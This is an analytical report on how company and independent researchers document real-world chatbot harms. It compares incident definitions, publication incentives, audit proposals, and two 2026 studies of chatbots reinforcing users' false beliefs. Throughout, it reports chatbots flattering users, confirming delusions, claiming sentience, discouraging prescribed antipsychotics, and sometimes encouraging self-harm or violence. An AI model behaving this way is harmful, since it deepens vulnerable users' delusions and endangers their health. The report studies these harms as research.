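# Insider and Independent Researchers as Sources of Evidence on Real-World AI Harms

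## What it means to document an AI harm

Evidence of the harm that artificial intelligence does in everyday use comes from both insider and independent researchers. An insider researcher works for an AI company, studies its systems or their effects, and needs the company's approval to publish. An independent researcher studies an AI system whose maker does not employ them, pay them or control what they write. Insiders have the best evidence of harm because they can work from usage logs, which are a company's records of conversations, accounts, safety flags and system versions. Independent researchers mostly rely on patients, court filings, news stories and their own tests of the public product.

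### Harm, flaw, risk and near miss

Real-world harm is damage that has happened to people, property or institutions through the use of an AI system. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doctors describe a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had read about the ill effects of table salt and consulted OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, where he read that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors think this probably referred to purposes such as cleaning. For three months he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He hallucinated and tried to escape from the hospital, where he spent three weeks.

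A model flaw is a fault in what a system produces, whether or not anyone acts on it. For example, the same doctors asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride. Its answer, which poisoned nobody, included bromide, with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning.

Risk concerns harm that may or may not happen. The European Union's AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a test for risk in medical advice from chatbots and similar tools, using cases that primary-care doctors refer to specialists. Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the recommendations carried potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a later paper on the same problem. The figure counts dangerous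 recommendations on test cases rather than injured patients, and a doctor reading the advice might have caught many of the errors.

A near miss is an event that could have done serious damage but did not. Three 20-year-old hikers on Mount Shasta in California reached the summit at 7:30 in the evening, came down in the dark and were lost by morning. They called for help, and the worst injury was a banged-up knee. Peterson (2026) reports in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* that the hikers later partly blamed Google's chatbot Gemini for their poor planning.

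An incident is one recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, though some definitions exclude near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the competing definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes reports from anyone, accepts near misses, as does *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, classifies near misses as "hazards" in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) and keeps "incident" for actual harm, including harm to mental health. Under the OECD definition, the Shasta rescue could count as an incident only because of the knee injury.

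Sidhu and colleagues also list as unsolved how to tell when one incident ends and the next begins, and how to count harm that a single model causes to many people. The answers can change a total by orders of magnitude. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found twelve matching entries, six of which described individual people. Two others summarized wide patterns of use, and with those included, the language model that did the counting estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

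### From employee to affected user

"Insider" and "independent" are the ends of a scale, and many of the people who report AI harm stand somewhere between them. Wei and Heim name users, victims, employees, companies, governments and outside parties as possible sources of incident reports. Sorting observers by how much they depend on the company gives a rough order:

| Observer | Usual tie to the company | What the observer can usually see |
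|---|---|---|
| Employee | Salary, often shares, and the need for approval to publish | Usage logs and internal tests |
| Former employee | Sometimes shares or a confidentiality agreement | What they remember or kept |
| Paid evaluator | A fee, and access that the company can withdraw | Whatever the contract opens up |
| Company-funded academic | A grant, free use of models, or data | Their own studies, sometimes company data |
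| Unfunded academic | At most a customer's account | Patients, volunteers, tests of the public product |
| Journalist | No pay, but some need for access to company sources | People who come forward, leaked papers, court filings |
| Litigant | Opponent in a lawsuit | Their own records, plus what a court orders the company to hand over |
| Affected user | A customer's account | Their own conversations |

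A paid evaluator or an academic on a company grant fits neither definition, because the company pays them but doesn't employ them. Former employees are also hard to classify, because they no longer work for the company but still have inside knowledge, which they may have agreed to keep confidential. Unfunded academics are easier to classify. For example, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), four physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who reported a case of new psychosis in a chatbot user, declare no funding and no conflicts of interest.

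An observer can be independent of the company and still be biased. A litigant who wants damages has a strong incentive to blame the product, and a journalist needs a story. Observers who depend less on the company can usually see less, but a litigant may obtain company documents through a court that an unfunded academic has no power to demand.

### Six questions about a report of harm

A source on AI harms can be reliable in some respects and very weak in others. It matters whether anyone noticed the harm, whether the report is true, and whether the cases are representative. It also matters whether there is a denominator for calculating how often the harm occurs, whether anyone has shown that the AI caused it, and whether the finding appeared in a form that others can check.

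AI harms can be hard to notice because a harmful conversation need not contain a shocking message. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that clinicians see a minority of users drift over days or weeks into delusion or suicidal crisis. It also lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can develop without any overtly unsafe message. Omissions, which made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests, are even harder to notice, because a patient whom a chatbot failed to send to hospital has no strange message to show anyone. Automated monitoring also leaves gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Such faults are presumably easier for a machine to detect than a user's slow decline.

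Even when someone notices a harm or near miss, the account that reaches the public can be false. On October 4, 2026, a helicopter crew lifted a 16-year-old hiker off a mountain in British Columbia. Haro (2026), in *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route*, wrote that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had sent him off course. Two days after that story, Haro (2026), in *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame*, reported the hiker's own account. The hiker said he had spent three days planning the route with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, had used Claude mostly to work out what to pack, and had accidentally turned onto an unmarked route. He is better placed to know than a reporter, though he also has a reputation to protect. His conversation with Claude would be the best evidence of what it told him.

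Even true reports can mislead if the cases studied differ systematically from the cases that exist, an error called selection bias. Databases that draw on the news are prone to it. Mengesha and colleagues note that these databases favor sudden, dramatic events in English-language coverage and miss much of the slow and diffuse harm. Company data is also prone to selection bias, since one firm's logs cover only its own users and its safety flags detect only what they were designed to find.

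Turning a count of harms into a rate requires a denominator, which is the total number of users, conversations or messages. The backcountry stories show why this matters. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who say they use AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year, Peterson reports. Yet the Mount Shasta office was heading for an average year of about a dozen rescues. Wyoming had logged 312 search and rescue calls by late October 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in 2024. With ten weeks left in the year, Wyoming could still finish above its 2024 total, but these totals do not yet show a wave of rescues caused by AI.

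For chatbots, the company usually holds the denominator. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues used that figure, and the assumption that people use other chatbots in much the same way, to estimate that Americans had 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot replied badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad replies rose by two thirds while the rate fell from about 60% to about 33%, which a count of incidents alone could not have shown. The estimate depends on numbers that OpenAI chose to release. It also counts bad replies, which do not prove that users were harmed.

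Even observers with excellent records may be unable to establish what caused a harm. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He gave them a transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT, which had told him "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed," and had discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the hospital prescribed. Shah and Morrin still call any contribution by the chatbot to his illness speculative and think the drugs are the more likely cause. The transcript better supports the narrower claim that the chatbot interfered with his treatment, because he cited its advice when he refused olanzapine. More generally, Pierre and colleagues consider it unclear to what extent such cases are new psychosis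 or a worsening of existing illness.

Others can check a published account only if it gives the definitions, the method and enough of the data to redo the work. Shah and Morrin printed extracts from the transcript, so readers can judge their interpretation for themselves. The doctors in the bromide case had no access to their patient's chat log and concede that they will never know for certain what ChatGPT told him. Their test of ChatGPT 3.5 shows only that it could have suggested bromide. Company figures can also be hard to check. OpenAI reported the share of "undesired" replies partly in graphs and relative terms, so Mengesha and colleagues had to use simplifying assumptions to estimate the absolute percentages.

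### Noticing times publishing

Limited freedom to publish can offset a better view of AI harms. The chance that an observer puts a harm on the public record is the chance that she notices it multiplied by the chance that she publishes what she notices. In an invented example, an insider notices 90% of harms and publishes 10% of those, while an outsider notices 5% and publishes 90% of those. The insider therefore puts 9% of all harms on the record, and the outsider 4.5%.

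- Insider: 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, or 9% of all harms
- Outsider: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, or 4.5% of all harms

Out of 1,000 harms, the insider puts 90 on the public record and the outsider 45, even though nine in ten of the insider's findings are never made public.

The insider's lead depends on how much the company lets her publish. The two observers record the same number of harms when 0.90 × *p* = 0.045, where *p* is the insider's publication rate, so *p* = 0.05. Below that rate the outsider records more. At 4%, the insider records 36 harms and the outsider 45. The outsider would also record more if the insider's publication rate were 10%, as before, but the outsider noticed more than 10% of harms and still published 90% of them. With the original numbers, the two records together cover between 90 of the 1,000 harms, if the insider's record includes all of the outsider's, and 135, if they don't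 overlap at all. At least 865 harms therefore go unrecorded.

A reader can't tell from either total whether the recorded cases are typical. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that 100 of the 1,000 harms are severe. A company that approves only reassuring findings could release 90 mild cases, while an outsider who hears mostly about deaths and hospital stays could publish 45 severe ones. Someone who read only the company's cases would conclude that no harm is severe, and someone who read only the outsider's would conclude that all of it is, when the true share is one in ten. Doubling the number of cases from either source wouldn't correct the error unless the company changed what it approves or the outsider found a way to hear about the mild cases.

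## Three views on whose account to rely on

People who disagree about whose account of AI harm to rely on usually disagree about how to weigh researchers' ability to notice harm against their likelihood of publishing what they find. On the company-first view, company researchers deserve the most weight because only they can see how all of a system's users behave. On the independent-first view, a firm that profits from a product has reasons to study it selectively and withhold bad news, so its findings deserve less weight than those of people it can't silence. On the access view, the company keeps the data, and outsiders with a guaranteed right to see it draw the conclusions.

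Few people hold any of these views without qualification. Many critics of company research also want company data, and Anthropic has argued both for its own researchers and for giving outsiders access. People disagree mostly about what to believe now, when outsiders usually see only what a company chooses to show them, and about who should control access in future.

### The case for company researchers

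Company researchers can study ordinary conversations as well as those that lead to hospital stays or court cases. When Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, its in-house group for studying AI's effects on society, it said the group had a "unique vantage point", with information that only the builders of the most advanced systems possess. It also promised that the group would report candidly on what it learned. *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026), the group's research agenda, extends the company's earlier argument that doing safety research well takes close contact with the most advanced systems.

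Some harms are also too rare for an outsider to measure by sampling. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an independent researcher persuaded 1,000 randomly chosen users to share a week of chats, there would be about a 50% chance (0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them belonged to that group. OpenAI can draw on vastly more users, but rarity makes measurement difficult for the company too. It acknowledges that small differences in method can change its figures considerably, and that a detector has to raise some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

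A company also knows which version of its system each user had. OpenAI estimated that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 had cut by 65% the share of replies in difficult mental health conversations that fell short of the company's own standards, compared with the August version. An outsider who sees fewer reported cases can't easily tell whether the model improved or newspapers lost interest.

In a randomized experiment such as an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results. Any difference beyond chance comes from the product rather than the kind of people who chose it. Some researchers want much more of this evidence. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research on people. Two interviewees, one in industry and one at a non-profit,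 argued that policy should rest on evidence such as large-scale A/B experiments, which isn't yet standard practice. A university researcher complained that "we have such little evidence on the effects on people."

Outsiders struggle to fill that gap. Survey respondents rated lack of time as the barrier that had affected them most, followed by lack of funding and lack of participants. One interviewee lost a major grant and had to give up a neuroscience study of people using AI that would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another estimated that a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. AI companies already have the participants, and Bo and colleagues consider the value of the companies' data and research talent hard to overstate.

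However, about 71% of the survey respondents worked in academia, and only one interviewee worked in industry. That interviewee, who wanted the large experiments, also worried about the influence of commercially motivated companies on research. The study is therefore better evidence of what outsiders want from industry than of what industry researchers think.

Privacy is another reason to leave the work to company staff, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want a stranger to read. Anthropic searched about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead people toward false beliefs, values they don't really hold or actions they might regret. Its software grouped the conversations into patterns so that no researcher saw a particular person's chat. Roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. Anthropic acknowledges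 that it measured potential and mostly couldn't confirm harm.

It also reported that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and that users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. Anthropic couldn't say whether the rise came from the model, the users or the kinds of conversation they chose to rate. A defender of company research can still fairly cite the rise as an unwelcome finding that a company published.

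Finally, an outsider who finds a fault can write a paper about it but can't change the model, as the company can. OpenAI describes a cycle in which its staff define a type of harm, measure it, check their definitions with outside experts, retrain the model or change the product, and measure again. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its study of conversations: "We can only address these patterns if we can measure them."

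### The case for independent researchers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, accept that AI companies are in the best position to monitor the risks of their products, but argue that the companies also have "economic and reputational incentives to underplay them". After sorting papers from five AI companies and six American universities, they concluded that company research increasingly concentrates on models before release and neglects what happens once people use them.

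*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways, most of them legal, that a company can mislead the public without faking results. The simplest is to withhold what it finds. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that asbestos damaged people's lungs, because their own employees fell ill. Exxon's scientists produced good evidence of climate change in the late 1970s and predicted warming with remarkable accuracy. In both cases the companies could not fix the problem and preserve their profits, so they kept the findings to themselves for as long as they could. Technology companies may be even more likely to discover harm, because their products record how people use them, but confidentiality agreements keep their researchers from revealing it on their own.

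The asbestos and oil cases show that companies have hidden serious harm, but not that AI companies are doing so. Bak-Coleman and colleagues offer closer precedents from social media. Four employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

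Selective publishing is harder to detect than silence because each published paper may be accurate. Facebook employees reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by Facebook on a measure that failed, so an outsider can't tell whether the bans were the company's first attempt or the first that seemed to work. If a company tried 20 useless measures and tested each separately at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one would look effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, compared with 5% for a single measure.

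Researchers' study design choices can also tilt the result. In one paper on the benefits of Facebook for well-being, company researchers accepted findings with a *p*-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than one time in ten. In a later study, Meta and academic researchers found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using Meta's platforms before the 2020 US election. The *p*-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, and they treated the effect as not significant, although 0.076 would have met the well-being paper's looser standard.

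Correcting for many tests is good practice, and different teams wrote the two papers, so the contrast is weak evidence of intent to deceive. Another study from the same election project is more worrying. During the study period, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling the public, and those measures reduced such content on its platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution. The journal's reviewers and editors couldn't account for the measures because nobody had told them about the changes.

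Independent-first researchers therefore treat independence as part of a study's quality, like a control group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no reason to prefer a very large sample with a high risk of bias to a smaller independent one, and elementary statistics supports them. A random sample of 400 users estimates a percentage with a standard error of at most 2.5 points. A sample of 4 million has almost no random error, but if the company's way of classifying conversations shifts the answer by 5 points, the result will be 5 points off and still look very precise. However, independent researchers seldom get a random sample either, which weakens this argument.

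A policy manager at a non-profit, interviewed by Bo and colleagues, objected to the deference that company research receives. The manager said people assume that AI labs have the best scientists and so must know what they are talking about, "which I think is very problematic." A student interviewee also saw a prejudice in the other direction, with people in AI safety believing that much of the good research hasn't come from traditional academia.

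*State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, presents the most combative version of the independent-first view. The coalition, whose members take no funding from Big Tech, complains that the big labs say they care about safety "but they won't let us under the hood". It wants money for critical research on AI's effects on society, laws that protect access to data, and research infrastructure free of both industry and state influence. It also reports that governments are cutting funding and threatening researchers, so independence from companies alone wouldn't satisfy it.

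### The case for outside judgment with guaranteed access

Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he argues that companies shouldn't "check their own homework" on safety, however ordinary or dangerous AI turns out to be.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the reasoning at length in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Companies can't simply publish everything, because some details are legitimately confidential and many need an expert to interpret them. Outsiders who work from public information can't establish exactly how a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Companies also have an interest in passing their own tests. Brundage and colleagues conclude that outside experts should examine the confidential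 material and publish their judgment of it, as financial auditors do with company accounts. Their proposal covers misuse, system errors and information security, as well as everyday harms such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that such audits could provide. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out any deception that matters at the highest. Brundage and colleagues describe the lowest level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible, so anyone who relies on an audit today still has to trust much of what the company says.

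An auditor mainly checks a company's claims against the evidence, whereas an independent researcher may want to ask something the company never thought of. Several proposals would give researchers the data to do this. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) recommends that companies share anonymized records of psychological harm with researchers and public health authorities. These would include borderline cases, in which a worrying pattern of use led to no reported harm, because they could reveal early warning signs. Strauss and colleagues want standardized access to logs from systems in use, and expect this to require some protection from liability, since disclosure could expose companies to lawsuits.

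Who decides which researchers get access is as important as what those researchers can see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are suspicious of industry but oppose a complete separation between companies and universities. They suggest that researchers could study sensitive data in "clean rooms", physical or virtual spaces from which nobody can copy it, as already happens with US census data. Boards with no competing interests would decide who gets in. Bo and colleagues propose that non-profits act as neutral intermediaries, arranging access to company data and keeping commercial influence out of the research.

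Outsiders who test only the public product need a different guarantee: a safe harbor, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Their terms of service often prohibited the tests that safety research requires, such as trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A researcher who reported a flaw could therefore lose the account she needed to study it. A safe harbor would fix that problem, but it wouldn't let her see how other people use the system.

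Companies have begun to make parts of this case themselves. In a report on a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) called understanding AI's effects on society "too big a job for AI companies alone". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety and is instead giving outside evaluators deep access so that they can share evidence and conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators inside every leading AI company to assess risks and significant incidents of real-world harm.

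### What each side has against the others

Defenders of company research can object that independent researchers generalize from whoever volunteers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* had to depend on people reporting their own cases through channels with "limited public reach". It cites articles by AI companies to show that many more users were suffering psychological harm. Independent researchers can establish that a harm exists and describe it in detail, but they often rely on company figures for how common it is.

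A less obvious drawback of guaranteed access is that outsiders with partial access may make mistakes that are hard to catch. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic's staff refine such questions over several weeks, but the outsiders couldn't because each round would have required another privacy review. They practiced on a public collection of chats instead, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to real conversations with Claude. This is a good argument for giving outsiders more time and better tools, but a weaker one for keeping them out, because nobody could read the underlying conversations to catch such errors.

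Independent-first researchers mainly object that they can't interpret a company's silence. If a company has published nothing about a harm, it may have looked and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never looked. They also doubt that experiments on users can do as much as supporters hope. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that many social media experiments ask people to stop using a platform for a few weeks, which is unlikely to reverse depression or extremism that built up over years, so a null result is only weak evidence of safety. Company experiments can also escape the ethics review that universities require, so outsiders can't always repeat them. Two interviewees in the study by Bo and colleagues cited Facebook's 2014 experiment on whether emotions spread through its network as an ethical failure.

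They also worry that access will compromise the people who receive it. An observer who oversaw the election research at Meta called the arrangement "independence by permission" because the company had to approve every experimental design. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that today's AI evaluators share too much money and staff with the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

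Proponents of access would answer that these are reasons to write stricter rules. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Brundage's own institute lists its funders. None provides more than half of its money, but they include some current and former employees of leading AI companies. Strict rules would reduce the pressure on auditors but couldn't remove it while companies can choose which auditors to admit.

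They object to relying on company researchers because readers can't check the findings without the data, even if a company scientist is honest and publishes everything she finds. They also object to relying on independent researchers, who can be completely free of company influence and still not know what happened.

### Six questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement is about facts, so evidence could settle at least some of it. For each question below, some findings should move an honest person from one view toward another.

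1. What can each side see? The company-first view depends on usage logs capturing most of the harm that matters. If researchers matched logs against medical records or users' own accounts and found that the logs missed many serious cases, its holders should give outside evidence more weight. If the logs instead contained many confirmed harms that no outsider had ever reported, independent-first researchers should accept that published cases are a poor guide to the whole.

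2. Do companies publish what they learn? A full list of a company's internal studies would help most, because it would show what share of the bad news came out. Prompt publication of damaging results, including fixes that failed, should reassure an independent-first researcher. Repeated discoveries through leaks or lawsuits that companies had shelved findings of harm should persuade company-first readers to discount the reassuring papers too.

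3. How free and unbiased are outsiders? If independent findings regularly shrank or vanished once better data became available, or changed according to who had paid for the work, independence would deserve less credit than its advocates give it. On the other hand, good evidence that threats, account bans or lack of money had stopped many studies should make company-first readers wary of treating a shortage of outside evidence as a sign of safety.

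4. Do auditors stay independent once a company has let them in? Supporters of access should worry if auditors whom a company pays or selects find fewer problems than other experts who examine the same material, or if critical auditors lose their access. Independent-first skeptics should soften if auditors publish seriously damaging conclusions and the company invites them back.

5. Can companies share usage data safely? One convincing demonstration that somebody could identify users from data prepared for researchers would be a serious blow to that method of access, though perhaps not to clean rooms. Several outside projects that exposed nobody and found harms the company had missed would remove much of the privacy argument for leaving research to company staff.

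6. Do legal duties to report harm work? The access view needs a guarantee, and a guarantee that companies can ignore isn't worth much. If hospitals and courts kept seeing serious cases that companies should have reported but hadn't, supporters of access should doubt that the law can deliver what they want. If mandatory reports instead brought out serious harms that neither companies nor independents had published, both the company-first and the independent-first views would look too dependent on what people choose to disclose.

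## What company logs and users' own records each reveal

Two studies from 2026 used very different evidence to examine the same kind of harm, a chatbot strengthening a person's false beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's records and is the source of the company's figure of 1 in 1,300. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* draws on the chat histories of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from a chatbot, by their own account or their family's. Researchers can use Anthropic's records to estimate how common a worrying pattern is, but can seldom learn from them what happened to the user. The 19 histories come with accounts of damaged relationships and careers, and of one suicide, but don't show how many other users are in the same position.

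### How Anthropic rated 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors are at the University of Toronto. They set out to measure a harm they call disempowerment, which can affect a user's beliefs, values or actions. For beliefs, they defined four levels of "reality distortion potential". At the lowest level, the chatbot gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings. In mild cases it lets a small error pass, and in moderate cases it endorses questionable beliefs. In severe cases it confirms a delusion, such as a belief in a government plot, or supplies fabricated information.

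The severe level covers much more than psychosis. Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears a rare disease because of very general symptoms. If Claude confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats, the conversation counts as severe, even if the user sees a doctor the next day and forgets about it.

The conversations came from Claude's consumer service between December 12 and 19, 2025. Software processed them in four steps:

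1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screens out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical help. It also removes conversations in which the user shows malicious intent.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads what remains and rates it. Where it finds moderate or severe potential, it also looks for signs that the distortion took hold, such as regret or an action that rests on a false belief.
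3. Opus writes a structured description of what the chatbot and the user did.
4. A clustering program groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarizes each group. The summaries contain illustrative quotations instead of users' exact words.

The rule about malicious intent may screen out some of the worst cases. One of the 19 users in the other study, for example, came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die.

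Sharma and colleagues checked the software against human labels, and more than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe), because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on those that humans had rated severe. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe sign, and the rest never reached the larger model.

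Privacy makes such checks harder. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes how three people labeled 100 conversations for an earlier study of emotional conversations. The conversations came from users who had chosen to share their data, for instance by submitting feedback. The three people's labels matched Claude's more than 80% of the time in every category they checked. People who send feedback may write differently from those who don't, so Claude's labels could be less accurate for other users.

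Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 of the conversations (0.076%, or about 1,140 of them). The corresponding rates were about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Rates varied widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any of the three kinds in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Software accounted for about 40% of use, so a chatbot that behaved exactly like Claude but attracted fewer programmers would have a higher overall rate.

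In the summaries, the distortion usually came from Claude emphatically agreeing with something the user already suspected. The user then built on that agreement and sought more of it. Claude seldom invented facts. In most groups of conversations, the distortion grew as the exchange went on.

### Why transcripts seldom confirm harm

The harm a conversation does may not match how dangerous it looks. Suppose a woman asks whether her partner is manipulating her, and Claude says yes. Whether that answer distorted her view of reality depends on how her partner actually behaves, and the transcript contains only her side. Similarly, only she knows whether a message Claude drafted for her expressed what she felt. Sharma and colleagues therefore rated conversations for their potential to cause harm and looked separately for evidence that harm had occurred.

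About 720 conversations, or 0.048%, showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some users thanked Claude for opening their eyes and went on to cancel subscriptions, end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. The search for such signs covered all of the roughly 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, not only the 1,140 severe ones, so about one in ten contained them. The corresponding share for actions was about one in 50, and typically the user had sent a message written by Claude and then regretted it.

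The transcripts don't show whether the other nine in ten users dismissed what Claude told them or believed it without mentioning it again. Sharma and colleagues think their counts are probably a lower bound, since people can regret something without going back to tell a chatbot. Most users who had adopted a false belief showed no regret. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, the thumbs-up rate was above average for those with signs of an adopted false belief and below average for those with signs of regretted actions. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss users who still held false beliefs.

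Besides missing cases, the software can raise false alarms, which push the count up. Even a low rate of them can distort a count this small. If the software wrongly flagged one conversation in 4,000 as showing signs of a false belief, that would account for 375 of the 720. Sharma and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%, but it covers only sampling error. They warn separately that the software sometimes misclassifies conversations and that readers shouldn't treat the rates as precise.

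### Nineteen users' histories

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* draws on a final set of 19 chat histories, which contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers, many of whom are at Stanford, used public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth to invite people to fill in a survey and upload their chats. They also received histories from the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. They excluded histories that were not in English, were hard to process or had no evidence of delusions.

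That is an average of about 250 conversations and 20,000 messages per person. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so a crisis that developed over months could be spread across many short chats. Anthropic's software analyzes each conversation separately, so it would not have connected the signs of one person's decline across 250 conversations.

The researchers read samples of the histories and listed 53 things that a user or chatbot might do in a message, which they refined to 28 codes. The codes cover flattery and agreement, romantic or friendly attachment, responses to suicidal or violent thoughts, delusional content, and users' mental health. The researchers then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, with the three previous messages as context.

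To check Gemini's work, members of the team labeled 560 messages themselves. Gemini matched the majority of the human raters on 77.9% of them. Raters who guessed would also agree fairly often, so the team reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.566, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 49% of the messages: (0.779 − 0.491) / (1 − 0.491) = 0.566. Agreement among the human raters was only slightly higher, at 0.613 on a similar measure. Some codes scored far below the average. Gemini's kappa was 0.08 for the code that marks a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, so conclusions that depend on that code deserve almost no weight.

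Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 for violence. More than a third of the violence flags were false, even among people in serious distress. The researchers didn't check the messages Gemini hadn't flagged, which may have contained more suicidal or violent thoughts.

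In these histories, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. It flattered or agreed with users in more than 70% of its messages according to one passage of the paper, and more than 80% according to another. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in either 33.3% or 17% of cases; the paper gives both figures. Even the lower figure is alarming, though it concerns only 82 messages.

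Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, than they otherwise did. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have both talked longer and received more affection. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison group of unharmed users. For the same reason, nobody knows how many contented GPT-4o users also had a chatbot that claimed to be sentient.

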